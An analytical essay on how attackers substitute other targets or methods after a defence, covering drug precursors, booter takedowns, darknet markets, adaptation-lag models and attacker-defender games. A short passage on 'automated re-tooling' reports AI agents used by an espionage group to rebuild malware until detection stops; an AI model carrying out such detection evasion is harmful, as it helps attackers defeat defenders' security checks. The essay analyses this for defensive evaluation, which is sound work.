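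Studies do not always find displacement among organised offenders. In *An Explicit Consideration of Unintended Consequences from Counterterrorism Policy*, Safer-Lichtenstein (2017) examined whether government action against radical animal-rights and environmental groups led to a shift towards actions short of terrorism, including by other groups. He found no displacement and some diffusion of benefits.

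Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times as strong as heroin, may be another counterexample. Overdose deaths in the United States fell from a peak of 107,941 in 2022 to 73,690 in the year to April 2025. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* describes a paper in *Science* that attributes the fall largely to a disruption of the illicit fentanyl trade. Filter disputes this, and one rival explanation is that many of the people at highest risk had already died. If the paper is right, cutting supply can reduce total harm when users have no equally deadly drug to turn to, as the formula predicts for a low qH.

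Differences in measurement also widen the gap. Enders and Sandler tracked several types of attack at once, and the OxyContin studies counted deaths from other drugs, but evaluators of street crime have most often checked whether crime moved to another place. If they always searched as widely, the measured substitution for street crime might be closer to that for terrorism.

Even so, part of the difference is probably real. Someone with an addiction will keep looking for a drug, and a trafficker with a cargo still has to get it to the border, whereas much street crime is impulsive. For a drug with a close substitute already on sale, an m near 1 over the first few years is credible, because sales, surveys and deaths all point to heavy substitution. For terrorism, the evidence supports a shift between methods but doesn't establish a value for m, which could be above 1 when counted in deaths.

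## How long adaptation takes to appear

An evaluator of the naval patrols against Somali pirates would have reached a very different conclusion with data up to 2011 than with data up to 2013. Such differences are to be expected because attackers need time to notice a defence, find an alternative and learn to use it. The adaptation lag is the time between a defence taking effect and substitution becoming visible in the data. An evaluation that ends within this lag makes the defence look better than it is. Measured lags range from a few hours to about ten years, depending on the case and on what the researchers counted.

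### A simple model of the lag

Suppose that the substitution share is zero when the defence takes effect and then rises towards a final value s*, quickly at first and more slowly later:

s(t) = s*(1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here t is the time since the defence took effect and τ (tau) sets the pace. The share reaches 63% of its final value after one τ and 95% after three. An evaluator who pools all the data from the start until time T measures the average share over that period:

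average s = s*[1 − (τ/T)(1 − e^(−T/τ))]

Suppose s* is 0.6 and τ is six months. As in the running example, p₀ is 0.5, p₁ is 0.1, q is 0.4 and the harms are equal, but no attacker gives up (d = 0). The retention ratio is then 1 − 0.75s.

| Length of evaluation | Average s | Measured retention ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| 6 months | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 12 months | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 24 months | 0.45 | 0.66 |
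| Long run | 0.60 | 0.55 |

With 100 attempts a year, the static estimate is that the defence reduces harm by 40 units a year. The three-month evaluation finds a net reduction of 36 units, but the long-run reduction is only 22. If the defence costs the equivalent of 30 units a year, it would appear worth buying at three months even though its cost exceeds its long-run benefit.

The owner of the defended target would see their own records improve even as the net effect worsens. More attackers leave as time passes, so the local effect grows from about 41 units a year over the first three months to 46 in the long run.

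Even the two-year figure of 0.66 is too favourable, because it includes the early months when few attackers had moved. An evaluator who looked only at months 19 to 24 would get 0.56, almost the long-run value. The pooled average takes about ten τ (five years in this example) to come within 10% of s*, while the current share takes 2.3 τ (about 14 months). Reporting the latest period separately is therefore worthwhile.

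The smooth curve is a simplification. Attackers may do nothing for months and then move together once one of them finds a way to adapt, in which case the model needs a delay before the curve starts. Most of the studies below measure how long total sales, attacks or illness took to recover, rather than s itself, and that recovery can include newcomers and ordinary growth as well as substitution.

### Precursor controls

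The American government has tried several times to cut off the supply of precursors, the chemicals needed to make methamphetamine, and in mid-1995 it succeeded for a while. According to *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009), the price of the drug tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35% and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. The price returned to its old level within four months, while purity, admissions and arrests returned to near their old levels within 18 months.

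An evaluation would have found a large effect after three months but little effect after 18. The result also depends on the indicator. Someone who tracked only the price would have concluded after four months that the measure had stopped working, even though hospital admissions may still have been well below normal. Prices can also mislead when purity falls, because a gram that is 20% pure costs four and a half times as much per unit of drug as a gram that is 90% pure and sells at the same price.

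In *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (2003), the drug policy researchers Peter Reuter and Jonathan Caulkins comment on an earlier analysis that found sharp falls in hospital admissions in three western states after new precursor rules in 1989, 1995 and 1997. The falls almost disappeared within 6 to 24 months. Reuter and Caulkins argue that the benefit depends less on the size of the initial fall than on the total harm prevented before the effect fades. If admissions halved immediately and then returned to their old level at a steady rate over 18 months, the measure would have prevented four and a half months' worth of admissions. A static estimate based on the halving lasting five years would give 30 months' worth.

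The size of the 1995 effect is uncertain. The quarterly price series that Reuter and Caulkins used shows no rise that year. Quarterly figures would blur a four-month spike, but a tripling should still be visible, so the two sources are hard to reconcile. Other data do support a temporary fall in use. The share of men arrested in San Diego who tested positive for the drug fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996, and national treatment admissions dipped in 1996 before rising again.

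The 1989 case is weaker evidence because emergency departments also recorded about a third fewer heroin and marijuana cases around the same time, although the new rule had nothing to do with either drug. Some of the fall in methamphetamine cases may therefore have had another cause, and some of the later rise may have happened because that cause ended.

### Takedowns of attack-for-hire websites

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, and many of their customers are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Police have repeatedly seized the sites' domain names. Because researchers can count attacks week by week, these takedowns provide some of the most precise measurements of how long attackers take to adapt.

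*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019 with the number expected from trend and season. Attacks fell significantly below that number in five periods, each of which roughly coincided with a police action, a court case or the closure of a forum. Finding the drops first and then looking for causes makes a chance match more likely, but the attack counts that booters publish on their own sites show large drops at the same times.

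The table gives the results for the closures and takedowns, and for two later waves of seizures studied in *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025). The last column shows the fall multiplied by its duration, which is the area that Reuter and Caulkins recommend.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
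| Police seize Webstresser, a large booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks, after a two-week delay | 0.6 |
| The FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| The FBI seizes 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks | 1.2–2.4 |
| American authorities seize 13 more, May 2023 | No clear effect | – | – |

Applying the 32% fall of December 2018 to a whole year would give a static estimate of almost 17 weeks' worth of attacks prevented, about five times the measured figure. The effect of the forum closure lasted longest, perhaps because it made every booter harder to find instead of removing only a few.

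These durations are less exact than they look. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) used traffic data from internet providers to study the December 2018 operation and also found a temporary reduction, but a smaller one. Collier and colleagues suggest that this is because Kopp's team modelled only October to January and so could not account for seasonal variation. Vu and colleagues, whose team includes all four members of Collier's, put the recovery from the same operation at about six weeks, not ten.

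The 2022 wave took down 48 booters, about half of those in operation. Twenty-five returned after a median of 19 hours, most under a domain name that closely resembled the old one. In May 2023 the authorities seized 11 booters, including nine from the first wave, and all 11 returned after a median of 42 hours.

How quickly the first wave's effect seemed to fade depends on the measure. The number of websites began to recover within a day. The takedown was a lasting success if measured by visits, because the reopened sites attracted 80–90% fewer than the originals. The effect on attacks, the measure that matters to victims, was gone in about six weeks. The two largest booters had escaped both waves and kept growing at about their earlier pace, so Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery in attacks mostly to small new booters. An evaluator who tracked only the seized sites and their reopened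 versions would have missed this recovery.

The season also complicates this case, because attacks often dip around Christmas. Two of the four datasets show a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The fall in 2022 was clearer and appeared in all four, but Vu and colleagues treat 20–40% as an upper limit on what the police achieved.

### Online drug markets and ransomware

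On 5 November 2014, police in Europe and the United States closed several websites on which dealers sold drugs anonymously. In *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017) followed five large markets, three of which the police closed, for 41 weeks up to and including the operation and 21 weeks after it. Sales, estimated from buyers' reviews, fell for about nine weeks, even on the two markets that stayed open. An evaluator who stopped at that point would have reported a diffusion of benefits. Sales rebounded in January 2015 and soon far exceeded their level before the operation.

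Only 6% of the dealers who had sold exclusively on the closed markets were traceable on the surviving two after four weeks, and 8% after twelve. The 8% may understate the substitution share, because dealers could have changed their names, moved to a market outside the study or gone back to selling in person. Newcomers could also have taken over the customers. The markets had been growing before the operation, so some of the later sales would have occurred anyway. The data were also too patchy for a statistical test, so the nine weeks are a rough figure.

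A wider dataset does show the loss of sellers. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* covers 39 markets and found a drop of 627 vendors after the same operation. The drop was larger, at 910, when Evolution, by then the biggest market, later closed.

In 2017, police tried to exploit displacement. The FBI took down a market called AlphaBay on 4 July, expecting its users to move to Hansa, a market that Dutch police had secretly taken over. *Lost in the Dream?*, by van Wegberg and Verburgh, examined which vendors then appeared on a third market, Dream Market. *Examining the Effects of Operation Bayonet on Dream Market*, by van Wegberg, Verburgh and colleagues, reports that Dream Market's user base nearly doubled in eight months, to almost 16,000. The steepest rise came in July, so the first substitution was visible within weeks.

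TNW (2017), a technology news site, reported that 54% of the vendors who moved to Dream Market had kept both their username and their encryption key. After the police revealed their trap, more vendors appeared there with no traceable history. A substitution share based on matching names could therefore fall after a well-publicised operation even if just as many vendors moved.

Ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment, can also return quickly. Vu and colleagues mention that LockBit, one of the best known, resurfaced a week after an international police operation against it in 2024. How soon a group returns is only weak evidence about the number of attacks, since the booters came back within days but to a fraction of their former traffic. LockBit also relied on affiliates, who used its software in exchange for a share of the ransom and could join a competitor whether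 or not LockBit recovered. To estimate m for this operation, an analyst would need the change in victims or ransom payments across all groups, compared with the earlier trend.

### Quick returns, new methods and lapsed defences

A booter owner who buys a new domain name already has the software, the customers and the skill. Practice can shorten this kind of lag further. The median time between registering a new domain and getting the site running was eight hours after the first wave and two hours after the second. But the owners did not come back sooner overall, because they waited longer before registering.

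Developing a new method or supply chain takes much longer. Dutch car thieves needed about ten years to bypass the immobiliser's electronics. Most methamphetamine in the United States used to come from small domestic laboratories. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance (2019) describes a long-term shift in production that began in the mid-2000s and changed the drug's availability, price and purity.

Studies of state laws from this period show how a local count can mislead. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimate that restrictions on medicines containing precursors reduced the number of laboratories operating in a state by 36%. But Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found that a stricter law requiring a prescription had no effect on the drug's price, and concluded that production may move out of state. In the Czech Republic, where small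 producers also dominated the market, *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found growing involvement of organised crime and foreign nationals after similar controls. Producers should need less time to adapt when many chemicals can replace the restricted one, as Brookings (2024) notes of synthetic drugs.

Sometimes the alternative does not exist yet, and the lag depends on when somebody else creates it. For instance, people who misuse a closed AI model may have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up.

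Slow changes are easy to miss if the data cover only the old method. From March 2019, the booters' own counts showed attacks growing again, while the sensors that Collier and colleagues used recorded little growth. The researchers believe booters were moving to a kind of attack that those sensors do not detect. Anyone relying on the sensors alone would have seen a lasting benefit.

A defence can provoke both quick and slow responses. Suppose that 20% of attackers move with a τ of one month, and another 40% move with a τ of three years because they first have to develop something new. The substitution share would be 0.24 after four months and 0.26 after six. It would eventually reach 0.6, even though it appears to level off between those two months.

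Harm can also return because the defence has ended. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped growing, while those on American targets grew faster than before. Growth in Britain resumed a few months after the advertisements ended. This was probably because new customers no longer saw the warning, so it is not evidence that anyone had adapted to it.

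Restoring a lapsed defence should bring back most of its benefit, but restoration will do much less if attackers have adapted. An analyst who cannot tell which has happened can repeat the original test. If a lock still stops 90% of attempts, as it did when new, it has not worn out, and the returning harm must be coming by another route. If the lock now stops only 60% in the same test, either it has deteriorated or attackers have learned to beat it, and p₁ needs updating as well as s.

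### Automated re-tooling

Most of these lags date from a time when people had to do the work of adapting. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), by Claude developer Anthropic, describes an espionage group linked to Russia that had automated part of this work. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware and, when one did, modified and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected.

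A new detection used to slow attackers down because someone had to rework the tools. Anthropic argues that AI has shifted that burden back to defenders, since capable attackers can, "at least in theory", get past detections faster than defenders can produce them. Anthropic gives no measured times, and it chose the case it describes because it was notable. The automation applied to one narrow task, changing known malware so that existing detections miss it. The case is good evidence that some short lags are shrinking, but it doesn't show by how much, and it is weaker evidence about the slower work of inventing new methods.

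In the model, a shorter lag makes early evaluations less misleading but also makes the defence less valuable. If τ in the earlier example were one month instead of six, a three-month evaluation would measure a retention ratio of 0.69 instead of 0.90, which is closer to the long-run value of 0.55. The defence would be worth less because part of its value comes from the period before attackers adapt. That period adds 9 units of prevented harm beyond what the long-run rate alone would give when τ is six months, but only 1.5 when it is one month.

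The loss is greater for defences whose whole value is temporary. Suppose that a new detection stops a group for four weeks, and that automation cuts this to two days. Each detection would then prevent 93% less harm, but a test on its release day would give the same result as before. A modeller who takes a lag from an older study should therefore also try a much shorter one, at least where attackers can automate the work.

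### How long to observe and what to report

Before an evaluation starts, the best guide to its length is what the attackers would have to do to adapt.

| What attackers have to do | Time to recover or adapt | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reopen under a new address | Hours to a week | Booters, LockBit |
| Find another supplier or marketplace | 3 to 13 weeks | Denial-of-service attacks, online drug sales |
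| Find a new source of materials | 4 to 24 months | Methamphetamine precursors |
| Develop a new method | Years | Car immobilisers |

Most of these are times to a nearly full recovery, which takes about three τ in the model, so a ten-week recovery suggests a τ of three to four weeks. The evaluation should last at least through the expected recovery and long enough afterwards to measure the level that follows. If the harm is seasonal, it should also cover at least one full year before the defence and one after. The evaluator should fix the end date in advance, because choosing it after seeing the data makes it possible to pick the date with the most favourable result.

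For slow adaptation, waiting for the final result may be impractical, but several signs tend to appear earlier:

- Attempts on the alternatives, including failed ones, can rise before losses do.
- Sellers can return before sales do. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni report that the number of active dealers was almost back to its earlier level within a month of the police operation, while sales took about two months to rebound.
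- Prices and purity can show that suppliers have found a new source while hospital admissions are still low.
- A change in the mix of methods can reveal a shift that the total hides.
- Attackers' knowledge of alternatives gives a hint of how many could move. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited the seized booter sites visited more than one of them, so many customers probably knew of several booters already.

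None of these signs gives a value for s, but any of them is a reason to extend the evaluation.

If a decision can't wait, the evaluator can still report an early result along with the long-run values that are consistent with it. In the model, an average substitution share of 0.13 over the first three months fits all of the following:

| If τ is | s* | Long-run retention ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.19 | 0.86 |
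| 3 months | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| 6 months | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 10.7 months | 1.00 | 0.25 |

τ cannot be any longer here, because that would require more than 100% of attackers to move. The measured retention ratio is 0.90 in every row, so on its own it is of little use for predicting the long run.

In principle, a second reading makes it possible to calculate s*. If the current share is a at some date and b after twice as long, the model gives s* = a²/(2a − b). Readings of 0.236 at three months and 0.379 at six give the correct s* of 0.6. But the result is very sensitive to small errors in the readings. A second reading of 0.34 would give an s* of 0.42, and one of 0.42 would give 1.07, which is impossible. Two early readings can therefore show that substitution is still rising, but they are seldom enough to estimate where it will stop.

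An evaluator could fairly summarize the three-month evaluation above by saying, "Over the first three months, the net effect was 90% of the static estimate, and substitution was still rising. The long-run figure could be anywhere from 25% to 86%, depending on how fast attackers adapt. We will measure the net effect again after 12 months." The evaluator should also state that the range assumes a τ of at least one month.

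## Choosing a substitution range and a way to model it

An analyst cannot measure substitution before a defence is deployed, and so has to borrow values from other defences. The table collects the figures from the preceding sections. "Unknown" means that none of the studies in those sections gives a usable value.

| Domain and defence | Local effect | Reappearance share (m) | Harm ratio (H/C) | Lag | Strength of evidence |
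|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street crime: hot-spots policing | 16% fall | About 0 in nearby streets, otherwise unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Strong for nearby streets, weak beyond them |
| Car theft: Dutch immobilisers | 37% to 60% fall or more | 0.1 to 0.8, depending on coverage | Unknown | About 10 years for a new method, otherwise unknown | Moderate |
| Car theft: publicised trackers in Mexico | 48% fall | 0.2 to 0.5 | Unknown | Unknown | Moderate |
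| Card fraud: chip and PIN | 67% fall on high streets | 0 to 1, central value 0.5 | Already in m, which is in pounds | Unknown | Weak |
| Hijacking: American airport screening | 79% to 86% fall | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Moderate for the local effect only |
| Piracy: naval patrols off Somalia | Fall of unknown size | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Weak |
| Coca: crackdowns in Peru and Bolivia | Fall of more than 50% in area | Up to about 1 | Unknown | Under 5 years | Weak |
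| Painkillers: reformulated OxyContin | 40% fall in misuse | 0.7 in sales, about 1 in deaths | 1 to 3.3 | 1 month to 2 years | Moderate, but disputed |
| Methamphetamine: precursor controls | Unknown (total hospital admissions fell by half) | Unknown | Unknown | 4 to 24 months | Moderate |
| Denial-of-service attacks: takedowns | Unknown (total attacks fell by 20% to 40%) | Unknown | Unknown | 3 to 13 weeks | Moderate |
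| Online drug sales: market closures | Unknown (total sales fell) | Unknown | Unknown | About 9 weeks | Weak |

An average of the m column would be meaningless because the values measure different things, including thefts, pounds, hectares and deaths, and the researchers searched for displaced harm over very different areas. The average would also depend on the weights. It would be near zero if every study counted equally, because hot-spots policing has dozens of studies and OxyContin has a handful. Weighting the domains equally would raise it to about 0.5, which is far too high for patrols and far too low for OxyContin.

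More research of the usual kind would not fill the gaps. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) examines 17 systematic reviews of measures aimed at particular places and concludes that they do not substantially displace crime to nearby areas. This is good support for the first row but adds little about offenders who travel further or change their method.

### Picking comparable cases

A reference class is a group of past cases that an analyst uses to predict a new one. The attackers' motive, the closeness of their alternatives and the visibility of the defence are better guides to choosing it than subject matter. For example, joyriders and people who steal cars for parts respond differently to the same immobiliser. The values below are starting points for a visible defence, and are judgements from a few cases, not confidence limits.

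| Attackers and their alternatives | Closest cases | Low m | Central m | High m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive or tied to familiar places, with no familiar alternative | Hot-spots policing, the Jersey City crackdowns | −0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| After money or a particular product, with similar unprotected targets in plain view | Mexican trackers, Dutch immobilisers, chip and PIN | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
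| Driven by addiction or an established trade, with a close substitute available | OxyContin, coca | 0.7 | 1 | Above 1 if the substitute is more harmful |

The main precedent for hidden protection is LoJack in the United States, where m was well below zero. But LoJack is one product, and some of its benefit may have come from arrests, so zero is a more cautious central value for a hidden device that produces no arrests. No one has measured m for terrorism, so an analyst there should use the bounds described below rather than a borrowed figure.

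Suppose a railway puts alarms and warning signs along one line to stop thieves from cutting out copper cable. The middle row fits this case best, because the thieves want cable to sell to scrap dealers, can find the same cable on other lines, and can see from the signs which line to avoid. The row's low value is close to what Gonzalez-Navarro found for the same car models in other Mexican states, and its central value is close to his figure with other models included. Its high value comes from Dutch immobilisers when half the cars had one.

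The railway has only a test result, which an analyst should not simply multiply by 1 − m. It is better to work out the substitution share that m implies and put that into the original formula:

s = m(p₀ − (1 − d)p₁) / (qH/C − mp₁)

Suppose thieves succeed in 80% of attempts without the alarms and 30% with them. Suppose also that 10% give up, and that an attempt on another line succeeds 80% of the time and does the same harm. The static estimate is 50 fewer thefts per 100 attempts.

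| m | s | Local effect | Net effect | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 57 | 46 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 65 | 33 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 76 | 15 | 0.30 |

If a case could belong to two classes, the range should cover both. If the attackers are a mixture, such as teenagers and a professional gang, modeling them as two groups is better, because those who move may be much more capable than those already attacking the alternative.

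Brown and Cox give an invented example in which pushing attackers from attack type A to type B could increase the number of successful attacks, even though past attacks succeeded 46% of the time at A and only 11% at B. Elite attackers had made 1,000 of the 1,100 attempts at A but only 11 of the 1,011 attempts at B. They succeeded in 50% of their attempts at A and 91% at B, while ordinary attackers succeeded in 5% at A and 10% at B. If the 1,000 elite attempts moved to B and succeeded as often as the earlier 11, there would be about 909 successes instead of 500. An analyst who took q from B's overall record would have predicted about 109.

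### Fixed discounts and bounds

There are four common ways to put substitution into a model.

| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed discount | A retention ratio, or m, from a similar case | Comparing defences that attackers can avoid to different degrees |
| Bounds | Success rates and harm at the target and the alternative | The range is too wide for a decision, or the analyst has missed an alternative |
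| Choice model | A list of options, including giving up, and a weight for each | Some options are close substitutes, or attackers differ in ability |
| Attacker-defender game | The attackers' aims and knowledge, and the damage for each pairing of defence and attack | Attackers are poorly informed or want something else |

A fixed discount multiplies the static estimate by one number, so with the central value above, the railway's 50 prevented thefts would be multiplied by 0.65. This is quick and easy to explain, but applying the same discount to every defence leaves their ranking unchanged, and substitution often matters most for the ranking. Suppose the railway could instead pay for identity checks at every scrap dealer in the country, with a static estimate of 40 prevented thefts. After a 35% discount on both, the alarms still look better, at 32.5 against 26. But thieves can't avoid the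 checks by moving to another line. If the checks prevent nearly all of the estimated 40 thefts, they are the better choice.

Instead of guessing a single value for s, an analyst can calculate the net effect at the lowest and highest possible values. In the running example, where the static estimate is 40 and 10% of attackers give up, the net effect is 41 − 30s. It ranges from 41 if nobody moves to 14 if everyone who has not given up moves. A defence that costs the equivalent of 10 units of harm is worth buying anywhere in that range, one that costs 45 is never worth buying, and one that costs 20 is worth buying if s is below 0.7. An analyst who could not defend any single value for s may still be confident that fewer than 70% of attackers would move.

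It therefore makes sense to start with bounds and build a more elaborate model only if the bounds leave the decision open. The bounds cover only the alternatives on the analyst's list, and a more harmful one could push the net effect below 14. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* describes an alternative that would have been easy to miss. After new security measures at the port of Rotterdam, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking, bypassing checks or supplying access cards and information. Analysts can look for such routes with a red-team exercise, in which people play the attackers and try to win. The National Academies warn in their review of the bioterrorism assessment that these exercises can become large and complex.

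### A choice model

A choice model gives each option a weight for its attractiveness and assumes that attackers choose options in proportion to the weights. Suppose three attacks have weights of 4, 3 and 1, and giving up has a weight of 2. A defence then makes the first attack much harder and cuts its weight from 4 to 1. With 70 would-be attackers, the model predicts:

| Option | Weight before | Attackers before | Weight after | Attackers after |
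|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 4 | 28 | 1 | 10 |
| Attack 2 | 3 | 21 | 3 | 30 |
| Attack 3 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 10 |
| Give up | 2 | 14 | 2 | 20 |

Attack 1 loses 18 attempts. Two-thirds of them move to other attacks, nine to attack 2 and three to attack 3, and attackers abandon the other six. As fractions of the original 28 attempts, s is 12/28, or 0.43, and d is 6/28, or 0.21. The analyst can put these values directly into the formula for the retention ratio.

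Data on past attacks can supply the relative weights of the three attacks, but hardly anybody counts the people who considered an attack and did nothing. The weight for giving up is therefore usually a guess, and it has a large effect on the result. Every lost attempt moves to another attack if that weight is 0, but only a third do if it is 8.

The proportional split is also an assumption. It means attackers who leave attack 1 divide among the remaining options as everyone else does. This is wrong if attack 2 is nearly the same as attack 1. American car thieves, for example, seem to have turned from General Motors and Ford mainly to Chrysler, rather than to all other makes in proportion to their past thefts. If all 18 attackers who leave attack 1 moved to attack 2, it would have 39 attackers instead of 30, and none of the 18 would give up. The usual remedy is to group similar options and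 let attackers look within their group first.

How the analyst lists the attacks can also change the answer. If attack 2 is listed twice, once for daytime and once for nighttime, and each entry gets a weight of 3, the share of lost attempts that moves to other attacks rises from two-thirds to seven-ninths, even though the attackers haven't changed.

*Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) gives a detailed model of this kind. To find an option's weight, the model subtracts the expected loss from failure and the cost of the attack from the attacker's expected gain, then multiplies the result by the chance that the attacker knows of the option. The paper applies the model to an invented chemical plant where a bomber can reach a storage tank in six ways: on foot by three routes, in a ground vehicle, in a piloted aircraft or with a drone. Attackers in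 this example know everything and want to do as much damage as possible, so each option's weight equals its expected damage.

Without new security, the risk to the tank is $18,899 a year. Better access control inside the site raises it to $19,003, and better perimeter detection with warning signs raises it to $19,248. Vehicle barriers, which cost $5,000 a year, cut it to $2,935. If attackers' choices had stayed the same, none of these measures could have increased the risk.

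The first two measures backfire because they mostly stop people on foot. An attack on foot would do $10 million to $36 million of expected damage, depending on the route, while the average over all six ways of attacking, weighted by how often attackers choose them, is about $126 million. An attacker turned away from the forest path therefore switches, on average, to a much more damaging attack. The example assumes that attackers can switch to any of the other ways, but a person who planned to carry a bomb through a forest may not have a truck or an aircraft. It also holds the total rate of attacks constant, so nobody gives up. Both assumptions exaggerate the harm from substitution, so the small increases in risk are best read as a warning to check what attackers would do instead.

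The result that McGill and colleagues call an upper bound on risk is not one, because an attacker who always chose the ground vehicle would do $200 million of expected damage per attack, well above the average of $126 million.

### Games between attacker and defender

In a defender-attacker-defender model, the defender first invests in protection, the attacker sees the investment and chooses the most damaging attack that remains, and the defender then responds with whatever the investment made available. For example, the defender might stockpile a vaccine and distribute it after an attack. In *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, Brown, Carlyle and Wood (2008) developed such a model for the National Research Council's review.

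Their numerical example includes the two defences below, here called X and Y. The numbers are expected damage before any response, in arbitrary units.

| Defence | Cost | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| X | 2 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Y | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

X also allows a response that takes 1 unit off attack 1. Y allows one response that takes 1 unit off attacks 2 and 3, and another that takes 2 units off attack 2. In this simplified version, the defender cannot tell exactly which attack is under way and has to divide its effort in advance.

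If an analyst expects attack 2 and treats that choice as fixed, X looks better than Y because it costs less and cuts the damage to 5, while Y can cut it only to 6. But an attacker who can see X will choose attack 1 and do 9 units of damage. The static estimate of X's benefit is 5 and the true benefit is 1, a retention ratio of 0.2. With Y, the defender does best to split its effort equally between the two responses, which reduces the damage from attacks 2 and 3 to 6.5 each. Attack 1 does only 6, so the most damage the attacker can do is 6.5. A defender with a budget of 3 should therefore buy Y.

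This calculation needs a damage figure for every pairing of defence and attack, but not the weights that a choice model needs. It assumes that the attacker knows those figures and wants to do as much damage as possible. Brown and colleagues argue that national-scale investments are too large to hide from taxpayers, and so from terrorists. That is plausible for a national vaccine stockpile, but less so for where guards are placed at one building.

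The model that Gregory Parnell and two colleagues at West Point published in 2010 has the same three steps. Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* reports their finding that treating terrorists' decisions as chance events can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate them. They still recommend using probabilities to assess attackers' capabilities, targets' vulnerabilities and the consequences of an attack. An earlier commentary by Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, proposes a decision tree that makes the same distinction. It treats the choices of the terrorists and the government as decisions, and acquiring the agent and the number of casualties as chance events.

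### The dispute over experts' probabilities

Ezell and colleagues saw less need for a change. They argued that every probability, whether of a terrorist's choice, an earthquake or a failing valve, depends on what the person judging it currently knows. On that view, expected consequences are a useful first indicator of risk. They also wanted experts to reassess the probabilities after each new defence, so their method produces a static estimate only if the analyst skips that step.

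Brown and Cox reply that attackers may act on the assessment itself. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they will probably fail. The two attacks ranked most likely then have no chance of happening. If the attacker instead chooses whatever the experts rank as most likely to succeed, any ranking comes true, even a random one.

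Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do research of their own. In the example with attacks A and B given earlier, light protection against both saves 36,000 more expected lives than heavy protection against B, the likelier attack, if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can learn nothing useful, and one who can research both attacks and prefers A when both would work. Their figures imply the following expected deaths:

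| What the attacker can find out | Heavy protection against B | Light protection against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who does not know which row applies can choose the protection with the smallest worst-case loss, which is light protection against both. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, called robust optimisation. It loses 60,000 expected lives if the attacker turns out to know nothing.

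That drawback is a reason to consider probabilistic analysis. If only the first two rows are possible, light protection is better on average when the chance that the attacker can research B is above 62.5%, and heavy protection is better when it is below. An analyst could ask experts to estimate that chance and add it to the decision tree as another branch. Brown and Cox accept that a decision tree can model what attackers may learn, but object to analyses that leave this out.

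They also cite research in which experts' forecasts of political and military decisions were slightly worse than random guesses. This is a serious problem for a method that asks experts what terrorists will choose, but someone must also judge what terrorists want and know to build a game-theoretic model.

One of the critics' arguments is weaker. Parnell, Borio and colleagues complain that multiplying many small probabilities would have made the attacks of 11 September 2001 look insignificant in advance. But an event tree adds up millions of detailed scenarios, so the total need not be too small even though each scenario is improbable. The critics are also not independent of each other, since Brown and Parnell both sat on the committee that faulted the 2006 assessment.

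Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, compared the methods on one problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They found that judging directly what attackers will do is complex, especially when attackers adapt, and that modelling the attackers' decision breaks this into simpler judgements. A model of the attackers' aims and knowledge is also more practical for correcting a static estimate, because it can recalculate their choices for each combination of defences without a new round of interviews. Ten possible defences can be combined in 1,024 ways, and experts who judge attackers' choices directly would need to reconsider them for each combination.

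### Attackers who are not fully rational

The main objection to game models is that they assume too capable an attacker. *In the Opponent's Shoes* (Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller, 2015) identifies three common assumptions: attackers choose the best means to fixed goals, care only about consequences, and judge their chances without bias. The evidence it reviews contradicts parts of all three. Terrorists' attacks often fail to serve their long-term political aims, and some terrorists seem to want a sense of identity or an outlet for anger.

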